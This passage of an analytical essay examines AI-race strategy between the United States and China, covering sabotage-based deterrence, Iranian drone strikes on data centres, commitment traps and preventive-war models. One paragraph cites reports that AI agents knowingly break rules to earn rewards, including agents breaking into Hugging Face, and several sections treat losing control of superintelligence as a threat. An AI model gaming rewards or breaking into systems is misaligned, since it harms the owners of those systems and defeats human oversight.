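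Abecassis doubts that milder measures would stop a project either. Developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before training ended and could restart. Malware that destroyed hardware would have to reach chips of different designs in buildings with different owners, and operators could cut the power before it spread far. In the AI war games Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other. This slowed both projects, but he has not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even air strikes halted AI development.

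Hendrycks and Khoja give more weight to the industry's fragility. They note that a few suppliers make the most advanced AI hardware, and they think powerful states could block those supply chains for months or years. A racing country could protect itself, but only by spending time and money that it would otherwise put into research.

Delaney also suggests that China might plant hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The Americans might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes, and a decisive advantage would have to come from military use. A false claim would destroy nothing, so it would be much easier to order than an air strike, although American engineers might eventually disprove it.

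How much damage is enough also depends on who is attacking. The leading country would have to keep delaying its rival indefinitely. A trailing country that only wants to avoid being dominated needs to set the leader back by no more than the leader's head start, currently about seven months. An attack far too weak to serve as an exit plan for the United States could therefore be enough for China.

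The race would then be level, with both countries close to superintelligence and the Americans looking for a way to retaliate. A defender of the paper pointed out in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that stealing the leader's model would also close the gap. But theft would not reduce the danger that somebody loses control of a superintelligence, and it would put the dangerous system in more hands.

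### Whether the threat of delay deters

Rehman and colleagues also argued that a racing state might continue even if it fully believed the threat. It would lose roughly as much by halting its project as it would if its rival sabotaged it, so it might as well take the chance.

The threshold formula for deterrence gives how likely a rival must think successful sabotage is before the threat of it deters them. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the United States and halting alone would leave it 50 worse off. Successful sabotage would leave it 60 worse off, because it would also lose the money it had spent. With these invented numbers, the threat deters only if the Americans think there is at least a (100 + 50) / (100 + 60), or about 94%, chance that the sabotage will happen and succeed.

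China could lower the threshold by threatening more than the project. If it could raise the American loss from 60 to 500, a 25% chance would be enough. Abecassis expects the logic of MAIM to push states from deterrence by denial (convincing the other side that it will fail) to deterrence by punishment (making it suffer even if it succeeds). Strategists usually consider denial more stable. Leaders would also find it much harder to order punishment on that scale.

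Alternatively, China could offer to halt its own project. If the United States lost only 10 from a joint halt, the original threat would work at a probability of about 69%. That is still high, but Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also be willing to limit its own AI development, which would make it easier for the United States to agree.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can still work if the other side keeps racing. Mild sabotage would show that a state was willing to go further, and it might steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, towards slower ones. A rival that ignored the warnings and kept going would reveal its intentions, and other states could then justify "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay superintelligence only for some years, until governments have something better. This is a more modest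 and achievable aim than the name "mutual assured malfunction" implies. But the sober next steps are presumably the attacks that leaders would be most reluctant to order, and milder sabotage works as a warning only if the rival expects those attacks to follow.

### Accepting the retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the United States can deter the sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said the country might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might well prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could go further by committing in advance to massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress, though they admit this would be risky.

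The nuclear warning that Hendrycks and Khoja cite to show that vague threats can work is also a problem for MAIM. If it has kept other countries from attacking the American power grid, it should also discourage them from attacking the grid to shut down a data centre. It is less certain that the warning would deter an attack on the data centre alone, but the vagueness they praise would leave China guessing how the Americans would respond.

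It is much easier to get approval to prepare an attack than to carry one out. Hendrycks and Khoja are surely right that spies and military hackers need little excuse to study a rival's data centres, since that is their job. But national leaders would decide whether to attack. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese missile strike on American soil without his personal approval. An American attack on a Chinese data centre would need the president's approval.

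The table applies this to a Chinese decision, using a ladder of measures based largely on Delaney's. The approvals and obstacles are judgements, because China does not publish its procedures.

| Measure | Who would probably have to approve it | Main reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model | Intelligence chiefs | Few, because states already spy on each other |
| Cyberattack on a training run | Top leaders | It might cost the Americans only a few weeks |
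| Hiring criminals to cut cables or damage a site | Top leaders | Somebody might talk |
| Killing leading researchers | Xi | Outrage, and reprisals against Chinese scientists |
| Missile strikes on data centres | Xi | War with the United States |
| Nuclear explosion high above the United States, to burn out electronics | Xi | Nuclear retaliation |

Delaney thinks that the last of these measures could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably could not intercept every missile if China launched several. He also considers this measure the least likely. The measures China could order most readily would generally do the least damage.

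Russia might be more willing than China to escalate. It cannot realistically catch up in AI, so it could not protect itself by quickly copying its rivals, and it has far more nuclear weapons than China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

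On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, counts the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

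Amazon divides each of its regions into separate zones so that the region can survive the loss of one. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire-suppression systems added water damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the sites' guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. Several large banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. But the disruption stayed local, whereas some of Amazon's past software failures had spread around the world.

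The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. In mid-September the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs, according to a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reported the same week that some customers had lost data permanently. Tangermann also described the war as showing no signs of letting up, so April's ceasefire had evidently not settled it. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but a claim by one side in a war is weak evidence.

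These attacks support one part of the case for MAIM. Iran was facing enemies with far stronger armed forces, yet it put expensive computing facilities out of action for more than six months with a few drones. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states that fear for their survival to lash out at data centres, and Iran's leaders had good reason to fear for theirs.

The attacks are much weaker evidence that a government would *start* a conflict this way. Iran was already at war, and it was not trying to slow down American AI. The Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment on this claim. The sites were also in small neighbouring countries, not the United States. And because American forces were already bombing Iran, their conduct afterwards is little evidence of how the United States would respond if a country with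 nuclear weapons attacked first.

The damage was also easier to work around than the length of the repairs suggests. Amazon told its customers to move to other regions, and a company training a frontier model might also be able to move its work if it had enough spare chips elsewhere. An attacker would have to disable most of the computing power available to a national programme to delay the whole programme by six months.

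The clearest response so far has come from investors. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex planned for the Emirates, and eventually to take a fifth of its capacity. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI still had not signed a lease by September, but did not establish that the strikes were the reason. If American companies build more of their computing power abroad, rivals will have targets that are easier to attack than anything in Virginia or Texas.

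### How likely a working MAIM is

No major government has publicly adopted MAIM. Mazarr wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking this way yet. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most accounts of Chinese official opinion suggested that China saw a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that attitudes can change fast, and that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

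Delaney tried to quantify the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gave a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. His figures also imply probabilities for the ways MAIM could fail.

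| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---:|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China delays American AI and the United States backs down | 25% |

These are one analyst's guesses, and he may well have changed them since. His figures imply that China is slightly more likely to foresee its own subjugation and do too little to prevent it than to force the United States to back down. The third row may be the most worrying, because it describes two nuclear powers attacking each other's interests with neither willing to stop. The calculation also omits the outcome MAIM's supporters would like best, in which the United States takes the threat seriously and China never has to attack.

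Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that do not depend on anyone ordering an attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their data centres and societies more resilient in case one breaks the promise. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would let one country take over. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack.

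Governments could easily order most of these measures. Companies already want to protect their data centres, and a government can easily promise not to launch an attack it would probably never have launched. But Hendrycks and Khoja think that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. A country that believed it could sabotage its rival this year but not next year would have a reason to do so soon.

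## How plans that would not be executed can cause escalation

An AI race could lead to war even if Gwern is right that the winner would never order an attack. A country may need to be much more worried before it gives up its own AI programme than before it attacks someone else's, so a threat too weak to deter a rival could still frighten it into attacking. Gwern could therefore be right, and so could Hendrycks and Khoja, who warn of panic, and other writers who expect war.

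### A threat that provokes without deterring

Suppose a leading country tells its rival to abandon AGI or face subjugation. In this invented example, the rival would lose 500 if it were subjugated and 300 if it abandoned AGI. If carrying on brings no other gain or loss, the threshold for deterrence is 300/500, so the rival will give in only if it thinks the leader is at least 60% likely to act, and it thinks the chance is 20%. But the rival can also sabotage the leader's programme, which would remove the danger at a loss of 40, including the risk of retaliation.

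| What the rival does | Expected loss |
|---|---:|
| Abandons AGI | 300 |
| Carries on and hopes for the best (0.2 × 500) | 100 |
| Sabotages the leader's programme | 40 |

The rival chooses sabotage because a 20% chance of subjugation justifies losing 40 but not giving up something worth 300. With these numbers, sabotage is better than waiting whenever the chance of subjugation is above 8%. Making the leader's threat more credible would not solve the problem. If the chance were 90%, the rival would rather abandon AGI than wait, but it would still prefer sabotage to both.

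The example depends on sabotage being effective and the rival losing little by it. If sabotage removed only a third of the danger, the rival would avoid a loss of 33 but incur one of 40, so it would do better to wait. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the ways to avert such attacks into protecting AI facilities, threatening to punish an attacker, and reassuring the rival. Protection makes sabotage less effective, the threat of punishment increases the rival's expected loss from attempting it, and reassurance lowers the 20%.

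*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) examines how the United States might offer that reassurance. The rival fears what the paper calls "trampling", in which a country with a decisive strategic advantage uses it to threaten other states' survival. Reassurance can work without fully convincing the rival. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would want to use it for trampling. If the rival puts the probabilities of these three things at 50%, 50% and 80%, the chance of all three is 20%. If American reassurances cut the last figure to 30%, the total falls to 7.5%, just below the point at which the rival in the example would attack.

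A rival that is certain of the winner's restraint has no such motive for attacking. Its expected loss from waiting is zero, so sabotage would not be worth even a small loss. If everyone knew that no president would use the lead, Gwern's argument would imply that the race was futile but not dangerous. The case for escalation requires the rival to be less sure of the president's reluctance than Gwern is, though perhaps only slightly. If the rival's loss from subjugation were 5,000 instead of 500, a chance of just under 1% that the president would use the lead would be enough to motivate an attack.

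### Planning against what a rival could do

Governments can count a rival's missiles and photograph its data centres, but they cannot observe whether its president would be willing to attack. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than the United States, yet its leaders worried that President Reagan might attack without warning. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB, ordered his agents abroad to look for signs of preparation, such as lights on late in government offices. The Americans were also about to put missiles in West Germany that Soviet officials thought could hit Moscow within ten minutes.

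In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its officers practised the procedure for using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders responded by putting some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about whether anyone in Moscow expected an attack. Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets seemed so afraid of an attack that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended one. His reluctance to attack was genuine, but it did little to calm the Soviets because they could not see it.

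A rival that trusted the current president might still fear the United States. Patell and Guest point out that the United States shows restraint today while other countries can still punish it, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would act once they could not. A new president might also take office with different intentions, or the current one might become more aggressive as domination became possible.

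Private companies build the most advanced American AI, but this does little to reduce the risk of escalation. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. Officials in Beijing might similarly link an American chief executive's plan for dominance to the state, although he has no authority to carry it out.

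### When a rival calls the bluff

A president who never meant to carry out a threat may feel compelled to do so if a rival defies it. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the "commitment trap" in a 2000 article. American officials had hinted that the United States might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Sagan accepted that the hint might deter some attacks. But if one came anyway, the president would face pressure to use nuclear weapons so that other countries would keep believing American threats.

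Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a threat there is a 30% chance that a rival will do something provocative and a 5% chance that the president will respond to a provocation with war. The overall chance of war is 1.5%. A public threat cuts the chance of provocation to 10%, but it also stakes the president's reputation on responding, so he is now 40% likely to fight if provoked. The overall chance of war rises to 4%. The threat prevents two-thirds of the provocations but makes war more than twice as likely, because it turns a merely stated strategy into a partly executable one when deterrence fails.

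President Kennedy was in roughly this position over Cuba. In September 1962 he warned publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles on the island. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen later suggested that Kennedy had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not cross it. On 16 October, after learning that they had crossed it, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. He would probably have acted anyway, since missiles so close to Florida would have alarmed any president, but he clearly felt that his warning had narrowed his choices.

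Leaders can sometimes leave a threat unexecuted without appearing to back down. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay a terrible price if it used chemical weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Bush had already decided privately against using nuclear weapons, and he did not use them. Few people thought he had backed down, because he had not said what the price would be and was already winning the war. A president who had told voters that the United States would never let China build a superintelligence would find it harder to let China build one without appearing to back down.

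### Leaving the decision to someone else

As Schelling pointed out, a government that expects its leader to hesitate can make its threats more credible by delegating the decision to carry them out to an officer, or by automating it. The government must then accept whatever the officer or machine does.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member, the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped calm him down. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing, but neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev would have made the decision.

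AI would allow governments to delegate many more decisions to machines, even the launch of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks has described this as potentially stabilizing because it could make retaliation more certain, but also dangerous because it could make accidents more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, but they doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automation, which weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to copy.

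Rendall and colleagues are also unsure that AI would judge a crisis well. An AI short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy might find ways to manipulate it. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed everyone was rational might have made mistakes in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. They also cite recent evidence that AIs knowingly break rules to earn rewards, including reports on the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

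If two rival countries each have an automated system with a 2% chance per year of starting an attack by mistake, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them will do so within ten years. The 2% figure is invented, but any yearly risk would add up across both countries for as long as the rivalry lasted.

### Striking before it is too late

In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon argued that because war is destructive, there should always be some peaceful deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach one because each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to bluff. They may also fail because they cannot commit themselves to keeping the deal, which is the usual explanation for preventive war.

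Suppose two countries dispute an income of 100 a year for the next ten years. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of taking all of it and pays 100 for the war, so each expects (0.5 × 1,000) − 100 = 400. Both would do better with a deal that gave the leading country 55 a year and its rival 45, for totals of 550 and 450. But in a year the leader will have AGI and a 90% chance of winning any war. The rival would then expect (0.1 × 900) − 100 = −10 from fighting, so the leader could break the deal and take everything.

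If the rival expects this, it expects to get only the first year's 45, so it attacks now. The leader would be willing to promise to keep giving it 45, but nothing would force the leader to keep that promise. With these invented numbers, the rival will keep the peace only if it is at least 88% confident that the leader will honour the deal. A leader that would in fact be too reluctant to break the deal could still be attacked if the rival were only 80% confident of its restraint.

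Japan's prospects in a war with the United States were getting worse in 1941. After the United States cut off its oil that summer, the Japanese navy had reserves for less than two years of war. Its fleet was about 70% as large as the American one, but Japanese planners expected American shipbuilding to reduce that to about 30% by 1944. They hoped to win quickly enough that the Americans would accept a negotiated peace, and did not expect to conquer the United States. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

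President Roosevelt meant his pressure to restrain Japan and did not plan to start a war over it. The parallel with AI is inexact, because American restrictions on chip sales have slowed China's AI companies but not stopped them, whereas Japan's navy could not have sailed without oil. But Japan's decision shows that a weaker country may attack a stronger one because it expects to become even weaker.

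### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, without trying to show that it is coming or what it could do. They grant two assumptions that advocates of racing need: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue from these assumptions that a race would be disastrous, for three reasons.

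The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence could neutralize China's and Russia's nuclear deterrents, both countries would see the project to build it as a threat to their existence. They might try a limited attack with malware, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the United States would not risk a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman think American writers have given China and Russia good reason to worry. Amodei, for instance, hoped in his essay that military superiority could produce an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the dominance the United States enjoyed as the Soviet Union collapsed.

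They see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing. The United States might keep the project secret, but that would be very hard with so many buildings, chips and researchers involved. Or China might hold back because it thought it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security does not solve this problem, because protecting the American lead gives China more reason to attack, while failing to protect it lets China steal the technology and erase the lead.

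The second danger is losing control of the superintelligence. It could give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for anyone else to keep up, and researchers would then have the least time to work out how to control it. The third danger is to democracy at home, because the few people in charge of a system that could overwhelm foreign armies could probably use it to overwhelm their own government too.

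The danger of war bears most directly on Gwern's argument. He asks what the winner would do after winning, but Katzke and Futerman expect its rivals to act before anyone has won, so the winner's later reluctance would not prevent a war. However, their conclusion depends on assumptions they borrow. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, they would have much less reason to attack, and the Americans would have less reason to race.

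Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might convince itself to race despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one, which would be just as bad for America. A government that cared most about its own survival would go ahead. But this comparison leaves out the risk of war. If going ahead also brought a separate 12% chance of an equally ruinous war, the total risk of going ahead would be about 21%, and holding back would be slightly safer.

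They conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does. Their payoffs are as follows. (Their own table makes sense only if the first number in each cell belongs to the country named at the top.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the United States, 2 for China |
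| **United States races** | 2 for the United States, 0 for China | 1 for each |

If the other country is racing, a country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the other is holding back, it does much better by holding back too. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This low threshold supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections need not be perfect.

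The confidence required is so low mainly because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. Above 10, a country would race even if it trusted its rival completely, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers at RAND have modelled the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and they expect incentives to keep favouring speed until countries share an understanding of the global risks and design ways to coordinate.

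A gloomier essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of coming second. The essay treats a rival's monopoly as certain defeat, which Gwern thinks racing advocates have failed to establish. A country that expected the winner to hesitate would have less reason to launch a system it did not trust.

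### When it would pay to stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, works out when pure self-interest would lead a country to stop racing. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race or to pause and make their systems safe. A country that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but is less likely to. If a country that raced gets there first, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, which would harm both countries.

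Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control is *C*, which can exceed 1 because extinction would be worse than defeat. The model also includes how far ahead the leading country is and technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is low, a small lead makes victory nearly certain.

A country will pause alongside a rival that is pausing if

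*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Another formula gives the much higher cost at which a country would pause even if its rival was racing. Together they produce what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds. The table applies their formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, first to countries that are level and then to a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice.

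| Cost of losing control | Countries level | One country well ahead |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Both race ("Preemption") | Both race ("Preemption") |
| 2 | Both race or both pause ("Trust") | Leader pauses, follower races ("Subversion") |
| 5 | Both race or both pause ("Trust") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
| 10 | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |

In the Trust world, the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other, as in Katzke and Futerman's game. Subversion is a problem for Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety, because the leader is far enough ahead to pause, but the follower sees an opportunity and races.

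Countries can stop racing more easily when the winner's advantage, *W*, is smaller. If the countries are level, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 means that a joint pause becomes stable at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has almost the same effect, because countries that are less sure what it takes to win have less to gain by sprinting.

Boasting about victory could therefore do harm even if nobody meant to act on the boast. Suppose both countries put the damage from losing control at 1.2. If they think the winner's advantage is 0.7, they are in the Trust world and could agree to stop. If talk of permanent dominance convinces them that the advantage is 1, they are in the Preemption world, where neither will pause whatever the other does. The model leaves out sabotage and war, so it cannot show whether either country would attack. It also treats the race as a single choice that ends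 as soon as one country has superintelligence, while Gwern's question is about what that country would do next.

Roussel and colleagues argue that countries are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They point to open letters from scientists, opinion polls, and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence tells us more about the views of scientists and the public than about those of governments, because most of the official measures date from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

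### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the opening essay of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which responds in kind. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 partly to such uncertainty. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because satellites cannot count algorithms.

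Kreps concludes that it might be safer to get through this period quickly, provided that rivals can see what is happening. She assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power, without seeing the systems themselves. AGI might then help prevent wars, for example by letting a government simulate how an enemy would interpret a blockade or where economic sanctions might lead. Countries could agree on common methods for testing their forecasts without having to share one system.

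Kreps admits that a country that was open about its progress might put itself at a disadvantage if its rival was not, and that leaders might trust a wrong forecast. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another essay in the collection, thinks speed is itself the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. Competition also gives them reasons to hide their work, so the fast and open race that Kreps wants may be unlikely. She expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If it arrives within a decade, as many people now expect, the uncertain period will be shorter than she feared even if nobody speeds up.

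Her argument also addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war. Better information would help countries judge each other's strength, but it would not help the leading country make a believable promise about what it would do with AGI. If China could clearly see an American intelligence explosion, it might have more reason to attack. Japan's planners in 1941 knew that American shipbuilding would soon leave them far behind, and this was part of their case for war.

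### How likely a preventive war is

In a 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash asked whether AGI would tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

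This second finding is a problem for both sides of the argument. Katzke and Futerman worry mostly about an attack by the country that is behind, but a state that attacks to preserve its monopoly has already won the race. It would know from experience what AGI could do, and AGI might have strengthened its armed forces. Gwern predicts that such a state would do nothing. The low overall probability of an attack supports him, but the comparison suggests that the winner is less likely to hold back than the loser.

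The risk also depends on what leaders believe about AI's potential. Drawing on the RAND research, the newsletter Import AI raised the question of whether experts should tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, since leaders who believe them may be more willing to attack. Keeping policymakers uninformed would be a strange way to preserve peace, and they would not stay uninformed if the technology worked.

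Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might not attack. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether sabotage could destroy a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop apparently harmless research. But they do not dismiss the danger, because Kennedy was prepared to risk nuclear war in 1962. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

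The paper treats war as one of three risks of racing. The other two are that the United States might lose the race and that humanity might lose control of AI altogether. Its main recommendation is to avoid starting a race that may not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has loosened its own restrictions on selling chips to China, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race. But China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

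A war might also begin over Taiwan and its chip factories. China claims the island as its territory, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. This could happen even if neither government had a plan for using superintelligence against the other, as long as each believed that whoever lost access to the factories would lose the race.

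## Racing to stop a rival from winning, and whether restraint would hold

A government could accept Gwern's argument about empty victories and still race, because losing might be worse. An American president might be unwilling to use an advantage that a Chinese leader would use readily. The purpose of racing would then be to keep China from getting AGI first, whatever the United States did with its own. This argument doesn't require an exit plan, and it is probably the best reply that supporters of racing have.

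### An empty victory or a defeat

In the invented example of a race that a country was sure to win, victory brought it only 8.4 on average, because its leaders would seldom use their best option, and racing cost 20. Suppose now that racing still fails one time in ten and that defeat costs 150. Racing is then worth

(0.9 × 8.4) − (0.1 × 150) − 20 ≈ −27.4.

That is a poor result, but staying out could be worse. If the rival would then win with probability *r*, staying out is worth −150*r*, which is lower than −27.4 when *r* is above about 18%. The country's own reluctance now hardly matters, because even if victory were worth nothing, the threshold would rise only to about 23%. A supporter of racing can therefore accept Gwern's fourth premise and still support racing.

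The weak point is the figure of 150, which is right only if the rival would certainly exploit its victory. Suppose instead that defeat means a loss of 150 if the rival uses its lead ruthlessly, but only 10 if it merely pulls ahead.

| Chance that the rival would be ruthless | Average loss from defeat | Value of racing | Racing is better if the rival's chance of winning is above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
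| 100% | 150 | −27.4 | 18% |
| 30% | 52 | −17.6 | 34% |
| 10% | 24 | −14.8 | 62% |
| 2% | 12.8 | −13.7 | (never better) |

In the last row, the rival has the same 2% chance of acting that the winner had in the original example. A country facing such a rival should stay out of the race even if it is then certain to lose. The case for denial therefore holds only if the rival is much more willing to act than the country that fears it. Racing must also make defeat less likely. Here it leaves a one-in-ten chance of defeat, so if the rival's chance of winning was already lower than that, racing would make things worse, however terrible defeat might be.

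Mateusz, writing in early 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates several claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that AI could give a state a decisive advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough, and that racing is still the best choice once rivals have reacted. Advocates usually defend the last claim by saying that China would race anyway. Mateusz doubts that even great superiority would let the United States impose its values on China, since it failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The same doubt ought to reduce the fear of losing, because China would find it at least as hard to subdue the United States, which has thousands of nuclear weapons.

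### Whether China is racing

The 18% is the chance that China would get there first if the United States did not race. "Not racing" could mean anything from American companies carrying on at their ordinary commercial pace to stopping altogether for years, and China's chances would be very different in those two cases.

According to the 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, equivalent to a lead of one or two years. The safety laws then under discussion would have added perhaps 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model, reducing the advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. The chip sales to China that the administration was considering would have reduced it to about twofold. By these estimates, a country worried about losing should care far more about chip sales than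 about safety rules.

The evidence on Chinese intentions is less clear. Gwern read Steve Hsu's account as describing a fast follower, and his critics disagreed. Hsu reported "quiet confidence" that China would stay abreast of AI, and said that the people he met were not really worried if it took some years to get the best chipmaking machines. The two readings are closer than they look, because a country can spend heavily on keeping up without trying to be first.

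Gwern had also asked in 2024 where China's home-grown breakthroughs were. After DeepSeek released R1 that winter, a forum debate titled *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* took up whether the release had proved him and Garrison Lovely wrong. Lovely replied that he had never said China was not racing, only that the congressional commission had offered no evidence that it was. He also doubted that DeepSeek refuted Gwern. Lovely seems right on both points. R1 came out within months of OpenAI's o1, as we would expect from a good follower, so it was little evidence of whether China's government wanted to lead.

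Most specialists think China is not racing to AGI, at least in the American sense. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to use. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reached the same conclusion. Analysts at JPMorganChase write that the United States is betting that the best models will bring an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that wide adoption, especially in physical systems, will matter more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that people in China's AI industry talk less about AGI than Americans do, but names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as important exceptions.

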